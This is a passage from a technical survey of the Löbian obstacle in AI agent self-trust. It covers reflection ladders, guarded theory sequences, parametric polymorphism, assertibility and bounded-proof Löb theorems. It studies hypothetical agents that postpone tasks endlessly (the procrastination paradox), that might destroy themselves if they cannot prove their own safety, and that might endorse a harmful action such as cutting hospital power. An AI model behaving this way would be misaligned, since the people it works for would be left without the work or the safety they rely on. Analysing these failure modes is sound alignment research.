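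Given a theory T and a statement φ, T proves, for each particular k, "if k codes a proof of φ, then φ". Since the choice of axioms makes no difference, we can count all these theorems as axioms of T. The principle about general statements then yields a commitment to "for every k, if k codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the commitment belongs to a theory stronger than T. But the argument depends mostly on the step from the separate cases to the general statement, and someone who doubts the reflection schema could reasonably doubt that step as well.

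The philosopher Walter Dean objects that a person's reasons for accepting a theory may not extend to its soundness. A finitist, for example, accepts only reasoning about finite calculations, and may accept a weak arithmetic because it stays within that limit. Adding uniform reflection to such a theory yields all of PA, including forms of induction that the finitist rejects. Leon Horsten takes a middle position, arguing that reflecting on an accepted theory can warrant belief in its soundness without justifying that belief.

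Weaver considers rational agents that may act only on what they have proved. Once such an agent has proved that A is provable, it seems entitled to conclude A. But Weaver regards the general implication from "A is provable" to A as suspect, because it affirms the validity of every proof, including proofs that use the implication itself. An agent can avoid this circularity by first accepting proofs that never rely on the step from "provable" to "true", then proofs that rely on it once, then twice, and so on.

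The ladder avoids circularity in the same way, since each theory proves only the soundness of theories below it. Designers who trust ZFC therefore have good grounds for installing any finite number of rungs. But an agent on one rung cannot prove that a successor on the next rung up would be sound, although its designers have nearly the same reason to trust both.

### Endless descent

Gödel's second theorem rules out a circle of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next, because the first could combine these proofs to prove its own consistency. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that the theorem does not rule out an endless sequence of different theories, each proving the consistency of the next. An agent could use such a sequence to make any number of handovers. From here on the numbering is reversed, so that an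 agent with Tₙ hands over to one with Tₙ₊₁.

The obvious attempt is to define every Tₙ as PA together with the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁:

Tₙ = PA + (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ, for every φ)

This looks circular because each theory is defined in terms of the next, and there is no last theory. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies these definitions, but every theory in that sequence is inconsistent.

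To see why, let C be the statement "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent", and reason in PA + C. Pick a consistent theory Tₖ. By definition, Tₖ proves that Tₖ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves C. It also contains PA, so it proves everything that PA + C proves. Since Tₖ is consistent, PA + C is consistent too. But we reasoned in PA + C, so PA + C proves its own consistency and must therefore be inconsistent. So PA disproves C, and no theory in the sequence is consistent.

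The argument needs PA to prove, as one general statement, that every theory in the sequence proves the consistency of the next. Marcello Herreshoff's repair, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present, adds a guard that makes this general statement unprovable in PA. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC", and define

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ), for every φ)

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and a finite check confirms each case. Tₙ therefore proves ψ(n) and obtains the whole schema for Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. Łełyk and Walsh trace this technique to the logician Albert Visser, who published it in 1988.

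The consistency proof starts by assuming, within ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) is false. The guard switches off the new axioms of Tₙ, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ adds the soundness of Tₙ, and so on back to T₀. Only finitely many theories are built on PA in this way, and ZFC proves that they are all consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

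If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can prove this only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is inconsistent.

Consistency does not make these theories sound. Each of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent, even though for any given number it can prove that the number does not code a contradiction. To see why, let θ be the statement "every theory in the sequence proves that ZFC is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves θ. Take any n. If n codes a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ can verify this and so proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Otherwise, Tₙ has the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁. Since Tₙ contains PA, it proves θ, and therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves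 ZFC inconsistent. By reflection, Tₙ then proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Tₙ proves this in both cases, and n was arbitrary, so θ is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □θ → θ, and by Löb's theorem it proves θ.

An agent using one of these theories might therefore wait forever for a search to find such a contradiction. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a MIRI workshop, the agent also falls into the procrastination paradox.

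### How much trust an endless sequence can carry

A better guard would not remove the false belief. Pakhomov and Walsh consider statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", followed by a condition that a finite computation can check. An example is "for every user, there is a date after which none of that user's requests fails". Suppose a program lists an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next proves no false statement of this form. Then the first theory itself proves a false statement of this form.

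Their proof resembles the argument against the unguarded sequence. Suppose such a sequence exists and its first theory, T₀, is right about these statements. If we remove T₀, the remaining theories still form a sequence in which each proves that the next is right about these statements. Since T₀ is right about statements of this form, it is consistent with this true description of the remaining sequence. T₀ also proves that T₁ is right about these statements, so T₀ is consistent with the existence of a sequence of the kind we started with. A weak arithmetic that assumed such a sequence exists could therefore prove its own consistency, so no such sequence exists.

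For some statements about arbitrary sets of numbers, the limit is stricter. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that no endless sequence of suitably sound theories can pass on trust in these statements, whether or not a program can list the sequence. Pakhomov and Walsh can therefore give each of these theories an ordinal rank, which must fall each time trust is passed on.

Łełyk and Walsh show that endless sequences of theories exist even for the three-part statements about numbers, if no simple program has to list them. But a theory in such a sequence can imply something false about which theory comes next, so a predecessor that has to identify its successor's axioms from code could not rely on the sequence.

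An endless sequence of sound theories is possible if the agents trust one another about fewer statements. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps the guard ψ(n) and adds a single axiom to PA at each stage:

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent")

The consistency proof is almost the same as before. Soundness follows because every Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if ZFC is, which makes the one axiom that Tₙ adds to PA true.

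Knowing that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent is enough to trust its proofs of statements of the form "for every l, D(k, l)", where a computer can decide D(k, l) for any two numbers. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false statement of this kind, D(k, l) would fail for some number l, and Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that failure by direct computation. It would then prove both the statement and its negation, and so be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves no false statement of this kind.

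In a world that a computer could simulate, "the world is not destroyed before time l" is a condition of this type, so each agent can trust its successor's proof that the world will never be destroyed. Comparing expected utilities is harder, because the comparison may involve infinitely many future moments. Fallenstein and Soares put it into the required form when the agent can compute the utility of each moment, as a number between 0 and 1, and gives later moments smaller weights with a finite total. The successor proves that, for all times t and t′, this inequality holds:

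(value of the action up to t) + (the most it could add after t) ≥ (value of the fallback up to t′)

A computer can check this inequality for any particular t and t′. If the action is at least as good as the fallback, every such inequality holds, because each one includes a generous allowance for later moments for the action and none for the fallback. Conversely, the allowance approaches zero as t and t′ grow, so if every inequality holds, the action is at least as good as the fallback.

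The agents in Fallenstein's sequence lose very little strength. Each Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Proof theorists measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and this ordinal cannot keep decreasing forever, so all the theories from some point on have the same one. The main limitation is that an agent cannot use its successor's proof that a task will eventually be finished, because no finite check could refute that claim.

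Pakhomov and Walsh extend endless trust to statements of the form "for every x there is a y", such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Each theory in their sequence adds one axiom to a weak arithmetic. The nth theory's axiom states that some number p codes a proof of a false statement in a fragment of PA, and that a ladder of reflection above the weak arithmetic is sound up to height p − n. Since p − n is greater than p − (n + 1), each theory can prove that the next is sound for statements of this form. The fragment of PA is sound, so no such p exists and all the axioms are false. They nevertheless imply no false "for every x there is a y" statements, which are the statements about which the agents trust one another.

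### Trusting an exact copy for a limited number of steps

All the sequences so far require the agent to change its theory at every handover. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* counts this as a defect, because the agent wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also present, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself. Its theory is PA with an extra symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and with an axiom for every formula φ(κ):

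κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

The box stands for provability in this same theory. If κ is not 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may infer the same statement about κ − 1.

All the axioms are true whichever whole number κ stands for. They are trivially true when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is 5, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, which is what the axioms state when κ is 6. The same argument works from each number to the next, starting at 0, so the theory is consistent.

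The agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe for κ steps. Suppose the agent is considering a handover to an exact copy, and the handover takes one step and does no harm. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the copy will have proved that any action it takes next is safe for κ steps. The predecessor may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, which together with the handover makes κ steps. The copy can justify handing over to another copy in the same way, and so on indefinitely. An engineer who knows that the theorems hold for every value of κ can conclude that the handover is safe for any number of steps.

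The agent itself cannot draw that conclusion, because it cannot even prove that κ > 0. If it could, it could also prove □φ → φ for every φ that does not mention κ, and by Löb's theorem its theory would be inconsistent. This matters when the agent relies on its earlier work. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads the note a week later. With parametric polymorphism, the agent learns from the note only that the theorem is true if κ > 0.

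An agent that sees a copy facing the same decision has a similar difficulty. The copy's proof covers κ steps, but the agent may rely on only κ − 1 of them, and no time has passed to make up for the missing step. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent trusts its later self only because that self is later. The method also works only for goals that make sense over a limited number of steps, such as avoiding a disaster.

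### Changing what counts as belief

Weaver leaves provability as it is and gives the agent a second notion, assertibility, to act on. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Weaver adds assertibility to a theory such as PA, with axioms for how it combines with "and", "or" and "for every number". Under one axiom, any sentence A implies "A is assertible". Weaver deliberately omits the converse axiom, from "A is assertible" to A, and the logic does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

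The sentence L, "L is not assertible", shows why the step from "A is assertible" back to A is missing. If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. An axiom leading from "L is assertible" to L would imply that L is not assertible. This is L itself, so L would be both true and false.

The extended theory proves that everything it proves is assertible, because all its axioms are assertible and so is anything that follows from assertible sentences. Weaver changes the rule for acting so that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. When the assistant of Weaver's machine M reports a proof of A, M can infer that A is assertible and act without checking the proof. M can also act on "either A is true, or A is provable". This is safe if the original arithmetic is sound, because Weaver proves that the extended theory never proves a false statement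 of arithmetic to be assertible.

Handing over the power to act is harder. If the successor acts once it has proved that success is assertible, the predecessor can conclude only that it is assertible that success is assertible, which is one layer more than its own rule allows. Weaver lets the agents require different numbers of layers, written κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one more than the next. Any proof uses only finitely many of these symbols, and we can always find whole numbers that fit finitely many of them, so no contradiction follows. No whole numbers fit them all, because they would have to decrease forever. Weaver's simpler suggestion is to let the successor prove theorems for the predecessor but not act.

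*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory once agents can consider sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes changing the rules for belief by dropping the counterpart of the third provability condition. Under the new rules, an agent never believes a contradiction, and believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement.

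The treatment of knowledge still has a serious flaw. The new logic keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, along with the rule that an agent knows every theorem. Together, these lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it. This proves the sentence, so by the rule the agent does know it. This contradiction, a form of one that Richard Montague published in 1963, does not depend on agents knowing what they know. The logic can avoid it only by excluding such sentences, a restriction that the paper itself rejects as unrealistic for human-like agents.

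This argument does not apply to the rules for belief, because they do not assume that beliefs are true. For the same reason, the rules do not let a predecessor infer that an action is good from its successor's belief that it is.

| Construction | What an agent can trust another about | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite ladder | Everything the successor proves | A fixed number of handovers, such as seven | Each successor has weaker axioms |
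| Ladder along the ordinals | Everything the successor proves | Finitely many handovers, with the number left open at first | Each successor has weaker axioms, and someone has to know that the starting level is a genuine ordinal |
| Unguarded endless descent | Nothing useful | No time at all | Every theory is inconsistent |
| Guarded descent | Everything the successor proves | Without end | Every agent concludes that ZFC is inconsistent |
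| Fallenstein's restricted sequence | Statements of the form "for every l, D(k, l)" | Without end | No trust in a proof that a task will eventually be finished |
| Pakhomov and Walsh's sequence | Statements of the form "for every x there is a y" | Without end | Every theory has a false axiom |
| Parametric polymorphism | Safety for κ − 1 steps, even from an exact copy | Without end | The agent cannot fully rely on its own notes, or on a copy facing the same decision |
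| Weaver's assertibility | Any theorem an assistant proves, as grounds for action | Without end for assistants | Handing over the power to act requires a countdown that no whole numbers fit |
| Löb-safe logic | No general trust in beliefs | Not applicable | The rules for knowledge are contradictory if agents can consider self-referential sentences |

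## Checking that trust does not permit endless postponement

Several of these constructions let agents hand over to successors endlessly without requiring any particular agent in the chain to do the work. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

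Suppose the agent waits. At the next step it will either press the button or wait again, and it will wait again only if it has found an argument that the button will still be pressed later. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so waiting now does no harm, and it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do their work later.

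### The faulty step

The suggester–verifier agent makes it possible to locate the error. Let pressing have an expected utility of 1, and let the fallback action be to press now. Waiting is worth whatever the next version's action is worth:

EU(wait) = EU(the next version's action)

To wait, the agent needs a proof in its theory T of the statement W, that EU(wait) ≥ EU(press). If T has its own reflection schema, the proof is short:

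1. The next version either presses or waits.
2. If it presses, then EU(wait) = EU(press), so W is true.
3. If it waits, it has checked a proof of W in T, so □W.
4. □W → W. This is an instance of the reflection schema.
5. W is therefore true in both cases.

The suggester can offer this proof at every step, and the verifier will accept it every time.

The general argument for rewrites used the reflection schema and two assumptions about the environment. Both assumptions are true here, because waiting is worth as much as the next version's action, and the next version's fallback is as good as the current one. The error must therefore be in line 4. If every version waits, the equation above becomes EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true whatever EU(wait) is. Line 4 lets the agent conclude that EU(wait) is 1, although a button that nobody ever presses is worth 0.

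### Why an agent using ZFC presses the button

ZFC without added axioms does not supply line 4, so the suggester cannot complete the proof. The agent then takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. If the fallback action were to wait instead, the agent could wait forever without proving anything.

An idealised case, in which the suggester finds a proof of W whenever one exists, shows how closely the two problems are connected. If ZFC proves W, every version waits, so waiting is worth 0 and W is false. If ZFC does not prove W, the next version presses, so waiting is worth 1 and W is true. W is therefore equivalent to its own unprovability, like the sentence Gödel constructed for his incompleteness theorem. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove W, so the agent presses.

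One round of waiting would have been harmless, because the next version would have pressed the button. But if the agent could prove this, all its successors could prove it too, and waiting would no longer be harmless. Preventing this results in the Löbian obstacle, which means the agent must also refuse some harmless delays.

### Where the paradox returned

Herreshoff's guarded sequence of theories, which *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls Marcello's waterfall, overcomes the obstacle but is subject to the paradox. Version n of the agent uses Tₙ, which has the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁. The agent can prove that version n + 1 will either press or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a still later version will press. By reflection, a press will come in either case, so every version can justify waiting.

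These theories are consistent, so the agents never contradict themselves, and no observation ever refutes them. Their shared false belief that ZFC is inconsistent even suggests how a press could occur. If some number coded a contradiction in ZFC, the guard would switch off the added axioms for the version with that number. That version would have only PA, so it would have no general grounds for relying on a successor and would press. If ZFC is consistent, no such version exists.

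Replacing provability with truth does not help. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* introduces an infinite series of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences whose truth predicates come later in the series, with a similar guard. It then considers Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences, each stating that all later ones are false. If sentence 5 were true, sentence 6 and all the sentences after it would be false. But sentence 6 states only that the sentences after it are false, so it would also be true, which is a contradiction. The theory therefore proves that sentence 5 is false, and it can prove the same of every other sentence on the list. Someone outside the theory can see that if all the sentences are false, each of them is true. The theory is therefore unsound, even if it is consistent.

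Weaver's scheme for handing over the power to act has the same gap. An agent may switch on its successor if it can prove that the successor will act in some way, but switching on a third agent counts as acting. Every agent may therefore switch on the next, and the scheme never requires any of them to press the button.

### The probabilistic version

Using probabilities may not solve the problem. An agent that is only 99 per cent sure of its successors has a reason to press the button at once, but it may become completely sure and lose that reason. Fallenstein and Soares report that almost the same paradox affects a logic by Paul Christiano and colleagues that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities.

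*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a short proof for a related device, the reflective oracle. It answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Let aᵢ be the probability that version i presses the button, and let bᵢ be the probability that version i or a later version presses it. Version i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, and may press or not if bᵢ₊₁ equals 1.

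1. Suppose bᵢ is less than 1 for some i.
2. A press by version i + 1 or later is also a press by version i or later, so bᵢ₊₁ is at most bᵢ and is also less than 1.
3. Version i must therefore press. This makes bᵢ equal to 1, which contradicts line 1.

So every bᵢ equals 1, and every version is free to press or wait. Suppose they all wait, so every aᵢ is 0. The only remaining condition, bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁, holds because both are 1. The oracle is therefore certain that some version will press, even though none does.

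Ordinary probability theory would give bᵢ the value 0 if no version ever pressed. The proof avoids this by defining the event recursively, as either version i pressing or the corresponding event for version i + 1 happening. This definition does not determine whether the event happens if the steps go on forever. The proof for Christiano's logic does not define the future press recursively. In such a logic, "someone presses at some time" can have probability 1 while "someone presses at time t" has probability 0 for every t, because no finite proof can combine the statements for infinitely many separate times into the general one.

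Changing how the logic handles statements about its own probabilities is difficult. Christiano's logic satisfies an outer reflection principle, which means that if a statement's probability lies strictly between two values, the logic assigns probability 1 to the claim that it does. An inner reflection principle would express the same guarantee within the logic. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent assignment of probabilities that satisfies the outer principle must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the inner principle. A reader suggested allowing a small margin of error, so that an agent could never be certain of a future press. Other commenters sketched an argument against small margins but were unsure whether it ruled out this particular proposal.

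### Cures and what they cost

Discounting later rewards removes the paradox from the button example. Suppose a press is worth 1 now and loses 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay. Waiting is then worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses at once. If every version waited, the value x of waiting would satisfy x = 0.99x, so x would be 0. A 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step has the same effect.

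For reflective oracles, Benja Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals for which sufficiently late actions matter little, and then trying to prove that the agents choose well. This excludes some goals that people may have. A commenter on the post about reflective oracles asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who answers no cannot express that preference with discounting.

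Another commenter compares the agent's argument to a proof by induction with no base case. Each version relies on the next, but nothing guarantees that any version will press the button. Either a known last step or a quantity that falls with each handover and cannot fall forever would guarantee it. In the finite ladder of theories, the rung number is such a quantity. An agent on rung seven can put off pressing seven times, after which a version using ZFC presses. The same limit also eventually stops useful handovers.

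A deadline or a penalty for each delay would usually end the postponement. Some readers doubted that the paradox matters, since endless postponement seems impossible in a finite world. But an agent that accepts a false claim about what will eventually happen can go wrong in other ways, for example by waiting for a computation that never finishes.

A more selective fix is to trust successors only about claims that a finite observation could refute. Fallenstein's sequence works this way, since each theory proves only that the next is consistent. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls it the consistency waterfall. Łełyk and Walsh report that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had answered a question from Haim Gaifman by showing that sequences of sound theories with this property exist.

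No finite observation can refute "a later version will press", because a press may still come after any number of steps without one. The agent therefore cannot rely on its successor's proof of that statement, so it presses. It can rely on a proof of "someone will press within a thousand steps", because the version at the last step cannot leave the press to a later one.

Pakhomov and Walsh's sequence does not bring the paradox back, even though it extends trust to statements of the form "for every x there is a y", and "a later version will press" is a simple case of such a statement. The theories in the sequence prove no false statement of this form, so whenever a version has a proof that it may wait, a later version will press. Some version must therefore fail to find such a proof and press the button itself.

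Under parametric polymorphism, the agent must prove that the button will be pressed within κ steps. Its successor's proof would help if κ were greater than 0. But κ might be 0, and then only an immediate press would meet the requirement, so the agent presses the button. If the button were two steps away, the agent could not prove that setting out for it would lead to a press within κ steps.

### What remained unsatisfactory

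By 2015, researchers had two schemes that avoided both the obstacle and the paradox. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, Abram Demski's list from a MIRI workshop, notes that nobody considered either scheme the final answer, but that the reasons for their dissatisfaction were unclear. It therefore proposes further tests.

In the AI suicide problem, an agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself if it cannot prove that it will remain safe. The consistency waterfall lets the agent rewrite itself to use the next theory instead, but only parametric polymorphism lets it remain as it is.

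The imitation problem is that neither scheme lets an agent save time by copying a decision it has seen an exact copy of itself make. A commenter argues that a good scheme should not allow this. Suppose a reliable predictor announced that the agent was about to take a certain action. If the agent could infer from this that the action must be safe, it would take the action, and the prediction would come true whatever the action was. The commenter wants some particular version of the agent to have checked every decision. Demski therefore restricted the problem to copies that had decided for themselves, or to chains of imitation that end with such a copy.

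Weaver suggested that an agent choosing actions should treat "it is provable that A" as equivalent to A, no matter how many times "it is provable that" is repeated. The agent could then act on theorems in its old notebook, but it still could not rely on a copy of itself, because it could not prove how many repetitions the copy had used.

### A check for any trust rule

A designer can test a proposed rule in four steps:

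1. Take a task that is worth 1 whenever someone does it and 0 if nobody ever does. Make "do it now" the fallback, and give the agent the option of leaving the task to a successor.
2. Assume only that the successor follows the same rule. If the agent cannot justify leaving the task to it, go to step 4.
3. Check whether every later successor could justify the same choice. If so, look for something that must end the postponement, such as a deadline, a limited number of handovers or a value that shrinks with delay. Without anything of this kind, the rule fails.
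4. Replace the task with one that takes several handovers to finish. If the agent still cannot justify handing over, the rule prevents useful delegation as well as procrastination.

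## Limiting trust to proofs of bounded length

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but a real successor has a finite memory and can only act on proofs that fit into it. Suppose it acts only on proofs in T of at most N symbols, where N is a definite number such as a million. Write □(N, φ) for "T has a proof of φ with at most N symbols". The predecessor then needs only

□(N, G(a)) → G(a)

where G(a) still means that action a is at least as good as the fallback. This is bounded reflection, and Löb's theorem does not rule it out.

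T can prove □(N, φ) → φ for any particular N and φ. For any single string, T can prove that if the string is a proof of φ, then φ. Only finitely many strings have at most N symbols, so T can prove the implication by cases. Taking 0 = 1 for φ shows that, for each N, a consistent T can prove that none of its proofs of at most N symbols ends in a contradiction. This statement is written Con(N).

Each value of N needs its own proof, because a single proof of "for every N, Con(N)" would prove T consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Examining every string is infeasible because the number of candidates grows exponentially with N, as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) points out. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives more than 10¹⁶⁹ strings of 100 symbols, so the predecessor needs a much shorter proof of Con(N) than one that checks them all.

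### How long a certificate has to be

In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has proofs of Con(N) whose length is at most some fixed power of N. Pudlák (2016) reviews the later results in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*. The answer is yes for many theories, including PA and ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice).

The short proofs rely on partial definitions of truth. T cannot define truth for its whole language, but it can define truth for formulas up to a given complexity. This is enough for a proof of N symbols, because its length limits the complexity of its formulas. T proves that the axioms in such a proof are true under the partial definition and that the rules of inference preserve this truth. Every line of the proof is therefore true, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1. The same argument gives bounded reflection, because if the last line is φ, then φ is true.

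Friedman had also shown that for each theory T there is a number ε greater than 0 such that the shortest proof of Con(N) in T has at least N^ε symbols. The argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence δ that means "this sentence has no proof in T of at most N symbols". If δ had such a proof, δ would be false, and T could prove that it was false by checking the proof, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no proof of δ that short, so δ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in T, which gives a short derivation of δ from the assumption that T has no contradiction below a certain length, somewhat greater than N. A very short proof of that assumption would therefore yield a proof of δ of at most N symbols, which a consistent T cannot have.

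Pudlák obtained tighter bounds for proof systems with a rule for naming an object after proving that such an object exists. With this rule, the shortest proof of Con(N) has length at least on the order of N/(log N)². For finitely axiomatized theories that can code sequences, its length is at most on the order of N.

Adding T's consistency as an axiom makes the certificate far shorter. The axiom states that Con(N) holds for every N, so a proof for a particular N only has to substitute that number, which takes about log N symbols in binary. Pudlák and *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) both observe that Gödel's second theorem follows from this difference in length. If T could prove its own consistency, it would have proofs of Con(N) about log N symbols long, which for large N is shorter than Friedman's limit allows.

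### A million symbols against a trillion

Suppose a predecessor that can handle proofs of up to a million symbols is considering a successor that writes proofs of up to a trillion, and both use T. One available action is to cut the power to every hospital, and T has a short proof that this is worse than leaving the settings alone. Bounded reflection for this action then implies that T has no proof of the opposite conclusion within a trillion symbols. Because a few extra lines can turn a proof of a contradiction into a proof of anything, bounded reflection here also implies Con(N) for an N just below a trillion. The certificate the predecessor needs is therefore at least about as long as a proof of Con(N).

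For N = 10¹², the logarithm to base 2 is about 40, and N/(log N)² is about 630 million. This estimate is rough because the theorem leaves a constant factor open, but it is more than 600 times what the predecessor can handle. Friedman's limit alone would not show that the proof is too long for the predecessor, because if ε were 1/2, it would require only a million symbols.

A predecessor that also has the axiom "T is consistent" can write the certificate easily. It substitutes a trillion, which takes 40 binary digits to write, and adds a fixed number of further symbols. It can then trust its successor's proofs of statements that a finite computation could refute, as in Fallenstein's sequence of theories. But the successor has only T, so it cannot certify a still larger successor in the same way. The extra axiom allows one handover, as one step in that sequence did.

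Without the axiom, the predecessor can certify only successors with small limits. If a certificate for a limit of N symbols took 10N symbols, a predecessor with a limit of a million could certify a successor with a limit of 100,000, which could certify one with a limit of 10,000, and the sixth successor would have a limit of one symbol. These handovers are also the least useful, because the predecessor could have read all the successor's proofs itself.

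An exact copy with the same limit is a borderline case. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report that it is an open question whether a system can prove Con(N) within about N symbols, which they call the bounded consistency problem. They do show that a system cannot always certify, within a search's own length limit, that the search has failed.

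One example is a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect in a two-player game. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In a sound system no such proof exists, because finding it would make the program cooperate and so make the proved statement false. The search therefore fails and the program defects, so "This program defects" is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. A proof that the search fails would also show that the program defects, so it cannot always fit within the limit.

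The required proofs probably become much longer when the successor has stronger axioms. Pudlák conjectures that if T′ proves T consistent, then the lengths of the T-proofs that T′ has no contradiction of N symbols grow faster than any power of N. Proving this conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, which remains an open problem. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers someone who accepts only some weak system and wants to know whether PA is safe to use. If similar conjectures hold, a proof in the weak system can rule out only contradictions in PA that are much shorter than the proof itself. But some new axioms don't have this effect. Pudlák reports a result by Pavel Hrubeš that certain true but unprovable statements can be added to a theory while these consistency proofs stay short.

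### Why the obstacle returns when the limit is a variable

A designer cannot replace the separate certificates for each N with one theorem about successors of every size if the claim φ is the same for every limit. Every proof has some length, so "for every k, □(k, φ) → φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem applies.

The claim might also depend on the limit, as in "the successor with limit k keeps the grid running". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, covers this case. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable length limit that grows fast enough. If T proves

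for every k, □(f(k), p(k)) → p(k)

then there is some threshold beyond which T proves p(k) for every k.

The theorem requires a proof system that can express computable functions, write a number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations, so that a long expression need not appear in full more than once. How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof T needs to check another proof. If T can confirm within E(m) symbols that a given proof of m symbols exists, then f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(m) to be roughly proportional to m in practical theorem provers. In that case f(k) = k easily grows fast enough, and so does the square root of k, rounded down.

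The proof follows that of Löb's theorem but keeps count of the symbols:

1. Choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). The diagonal lemma supplies a statement L(k) that T proves equivalent to "□(g(k), L(k)) → p(k)".
2. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. T can confirm this within E(g(k)) symbols. Together with the definition of L(k), these two proofs yield a proof of p(k), and for large k it has fewer than f(k) symbols.
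3. By the assumption about f(k), p(k) is then true. T has now shown that □(g(k), L(k)) → p(k) for all large k, which is L(k) itself.
4. The argument up to this point is a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k. To get L(k) for one particular k, T only has to write in that number, which adds about log k symbols. For large k the total is below g(k), so L(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
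5. Steps 3 and 4 together give p(k).

A variable limit does not help, for the reason given in step 4. A general proof has a fixed length, while the limit rises with k, so the proof fits within the limit for large k. If T could prove bounded reflection for every k about the claim "cutting the power is at least as good as leaving the settings alone on a grid with k power stations", it would prove the claim itself for every sufficiently large grid. The theorem gives no such result for a single fixed N.

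The theorem can also be used to show that programs will cooperate. If p(k) is the statement that two FairBots cooperate when each searches for proofs of at most k symbols, the theorem's assumption holds, so they cooperate once k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to predict the outcome, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof.

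Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version for a limit of k symbols in PA with an added axiom about the two actions in a game. Earlier work on bounded cooperation had assumed that the length of T's confirmation of a proof is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues replace this assumption with a proved bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and have checked the result in Lean. This loose bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and these remain far shorter than k symbols.

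Nobody has worked out how large the threshold is, so a designer cannot tell from the theorem whether a limit of a trillion symbols lies above or below it. Levine lists a related open problem for mathematicians, which is how many symbols the shortest proof of φ might need, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols.

### Giving up multiplication

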